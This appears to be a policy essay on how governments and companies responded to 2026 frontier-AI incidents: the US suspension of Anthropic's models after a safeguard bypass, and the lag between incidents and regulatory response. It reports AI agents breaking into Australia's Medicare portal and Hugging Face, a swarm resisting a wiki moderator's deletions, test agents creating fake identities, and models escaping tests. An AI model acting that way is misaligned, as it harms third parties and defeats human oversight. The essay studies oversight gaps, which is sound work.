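On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic says they gave it 90 minutes at 1 p.m. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. President Trump reportedly approved the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

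The letter required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

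The law was poorly suited to the danger. American criminals could have used Amazon's method as easily as foreign ones, but the order stopped Americans only because Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written these powers for models that people use over the internet.

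The government also explained itself poorly. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a transparent process for doing so. Most of the government's case reached the public through anonymous officials. One told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

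### Whether the danger was real

Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic is not a neutral judge. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions.

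Officials who receive an alarming report can't always wait two weeks for tests. If the method had given the public all of Mythos's capabilities, an 18-day pause would have been a small sacrifice. It is reasonable to stop a model first and then investigate, as long as the investigation is quick and the government publishes what it found. This investigation was fairly quick, but the government did not publish its findings in any detail. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department's own testers at CAISI agree that both the old and the new safeguards are extremely strong. It is unclear whether anyone asked them before sending the letter.

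On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, quick reports of misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said Anthropic no longer needed an export licence (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Yet Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted the same day that outsiders did not know which changes had satisfied the department, particularly on access by foreigners.

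By then the government was influencing other releases. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at officials' request. An administration official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration first. Someone else familiar with the order called it "a de-facto licensing regime", less than two weeks after the June executive order had ruled out compulsory licensing. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, called the approach "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

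According to the Cairo Review, cloud companies could become informal regulators of frontier AI, because they host the models and can see problems early. Amazon's researchers did find the problem within two days of the release. But Amazon has also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells its own AI, so outsiders can't easily tell which interest it is serving when it calls the White House. Officials also heard the news quickly in part because Jassy happened to have a call booked.

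A common scale of severity would make the next decision less of an improvisation. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a method of getting past a model's safeguards on four questions:

- How much does it add to what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily could someone else learn it?

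If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's method would have scored low on the first question, and officials could have checked that in a day or two. But the companies would then be writing the standard for when the government may stop them, so CAISI should at least be able to set the scores itself.

### The Medicare breach

A few days after the order against Anthropic, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out the timeline, using unusually exact dates from documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

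Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it broke into the portal and took public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

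Most of the delay therefore happened inside OpenAI. Up to 54 days passed before it knew about the breach, and at least another 29 before it told the agency. The Australian agency then took nine days to pass the news upwards, which is poor given that its security centre works around the clock. On 23 September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the United Nations about the breach. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

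OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records or kept its access. The damage seems small, but OpenAI did not know what the agent had done, so the delay would have been just as long if the damage had been large. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and admitted that it should have responded better. Its chief strategy officer flew to Sydney to face a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Pearlman (2026) notes in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Sam Altman did not attend. Australia's parliament could not easily have compelled him to come from California.

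Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published advice on 24 July about the risks of AI agents, using OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face as its example. Nobody in Australia knew at the time that one of OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government website five weeks earlier.

OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in too. According to people familiar with the investigation, cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI missed the days-long attack until well after others had contained it and somebody had alerted the FBI. In another case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. The programmer Simon Willison relays a timeline in which the agents made about 13,000 edits in one week in June and created backup pages when they noticed a moderator deleting their work. Nolan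 (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September, though some employees had known for weeks.

### Europe and the research exemption

In October the European Union's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about models that had escaped from tests and entered other organisations' systems. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. By 6 December about five months had passed since the Hugging Face break-in, though the Commission could not enforce the relevant rules for the first few weeks of that time.

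Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. Some argue that its research exemption applies to such testing. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that the tests were ordinary research because they were meant to stay closed. The Commission can answer that a test that ends inside a real company's computers has taken place in the real world, whatever its designers intended.

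The companies' argument is weaker when the model is already on sale. The Hugging Face incident involved both an internal prototype and a version of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had begun releasing in June. If the companies win anyway, the law would not apply during much of the period when agents are least predictable, because developers train and test a model before they finish its safeguards.

### Models that nobody sells

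The Medicare agent ran on a model that OpenAI used only internally, without the safeguards of its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Such models may become more common. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release their strongest models safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones internal.

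Keeping models internal would bring back the danger of a few people having the best AI to themselves, though it might sound cautious. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An internal model can still write code, run research and, as Australia discovered, reach the internet.

Few rules apply to a model that a company never sells. California's officials receive summaries of the risks from internal use but can't stop that use, and Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend it. Export controls can apply to a company's foreign employees, as they did in June, but officials would first have to know that the model existed, and American staff could keep using it. Laws against hacking apply whether or not a model is for sale, but they usually require intent, and nobody seems to have intended the agent to break into the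 Medicare portal.

A regulator that controls only releases could make the problem worse. If a company needs permission to sell a model but not to use it, it can run thousands of copies on its own research while it waits for a decision, and its rivals and customers will have nothing comparable. The stricter the release rule, the longer the company has the model to itself. Any law that delays releases should therefore also cover internal use of the same model, from the day that use begins.

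### Why authorities are late

Authorities can be late to act because they don't know what has happened, lack the legal power to intervene, or don't want to, and each of these causes needs a different remedy.

Lack of knowledge caused the longest delays in 2026, and oversight could only partly shorten them. If a law like New York's had covered the Medicare breach and required a report within 72 hours of discovery, Services Australia would have heard within 57 days instead of 83. The rest of the delay came before OpenAI found the breach, so only better monitoring of its own agents could have reduced it. Private restraint helps most here, because the company has the records and can watch its agents as they work. A regulator could require such monitoring, but the company's engineers would still have to build it.

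A government that owned AI developers would learn more about what their systems do, though less than supporters of state ownership might hope. OpenAI owned the agent that broke into the Medicare portal and still missed the breach for weeks. Government laboratories make similar mistakes. According to Cai, in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in its own tests had created fake identities to get into secure systems, and that some had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people". American state ownership would not have helped Australia, which would have learned of the breach only when Washington chose to share it.

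A legislature can give regulators powers they lack, but the law has to cover the right events. Services Australia cannot make other organisations tell it about breaches that expose Medicare numbers, and the federal auditor has recommended that it get that power, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. But a rule about Medicare numbers would not have covered OpenAI's agent, which apparently saw none. State ownership would remove most legal obstacles at home, because a government can give orders to its own laboratory. Private restraint, such as Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos in April, makes those obstacles matter less while it lasts.

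Unwillingness is harder to identify, because officials who hesitate may just be careful. The Commission has had its powers since August and some answers since the autumn, but outsiders still can't tell whether it is building a strong case or avoiding a fight with Washington. The US government's choice is clearer. According to CyberScoop, industry supporters who feared delays shaped the June executive order, so when an emergency came ten days later, officials had to use a law meant for another purpose.

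State ownership would probably make regulators less willing to act. A government that runs an AI project has promised the public results, and it has to admit its own failures to correct them. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, partly because critics thought it put promotion ahead of regulation. Oversight can reduce the problem by attaching consequences to inaction. Under licensing, for instance, a company can't release a model until an official decides whether to approve it. Private restraint still depends on whether a company can stay competitive if it waits while its rivals continue.

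### How to tell whether the gap is closing

The simplest measure is to publish three intervals for every serious incident: how long the company took to notice, how long it then took to tell those harmed, and how long the authorities took to respond. In the Medicare breach, the company took up to 54 days to notice and at least 29 more to tell those harmed, and the news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. If companies monitored agents properly, they should notice within hours. Governments can also move much faster than nine days, since CRITIC, the American warning system of 1959, got urgent intelligence to the White House in less than an hour.

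The average delay could fall just because companies stopped reporting embarrassing cases, so regulators should also track the share of incidents they first hear about from victims, competitors or journalists. If that share rose while the average delay fell, companies would probably be hiding more. An evaluator could also run a drill by planting a harmless fake break-in in a company's test records, without warning the security team, and timing how long a report takes to reach the right official.

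The useful measure of how quickly regulators can check internal models is how many days a company uses a new model before government testers see it. Emergency orders should be judged by how often the government publishes its reasons and whether later tests support those reasons. If a government issued ten orders quickly but could justify only two, companies would soon have good reason to fight every order in court.

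How much these delays matter depends on how long a dangerous capability stays with a few organisations. About five months after Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model, anyone could download a Chinese model that an American developer found roughly as good as Mythos at building exploits. The 96 days between the Medicare breach and its public disclosure were shorter than that, but the same delay would be too long if open models caught up in three months.
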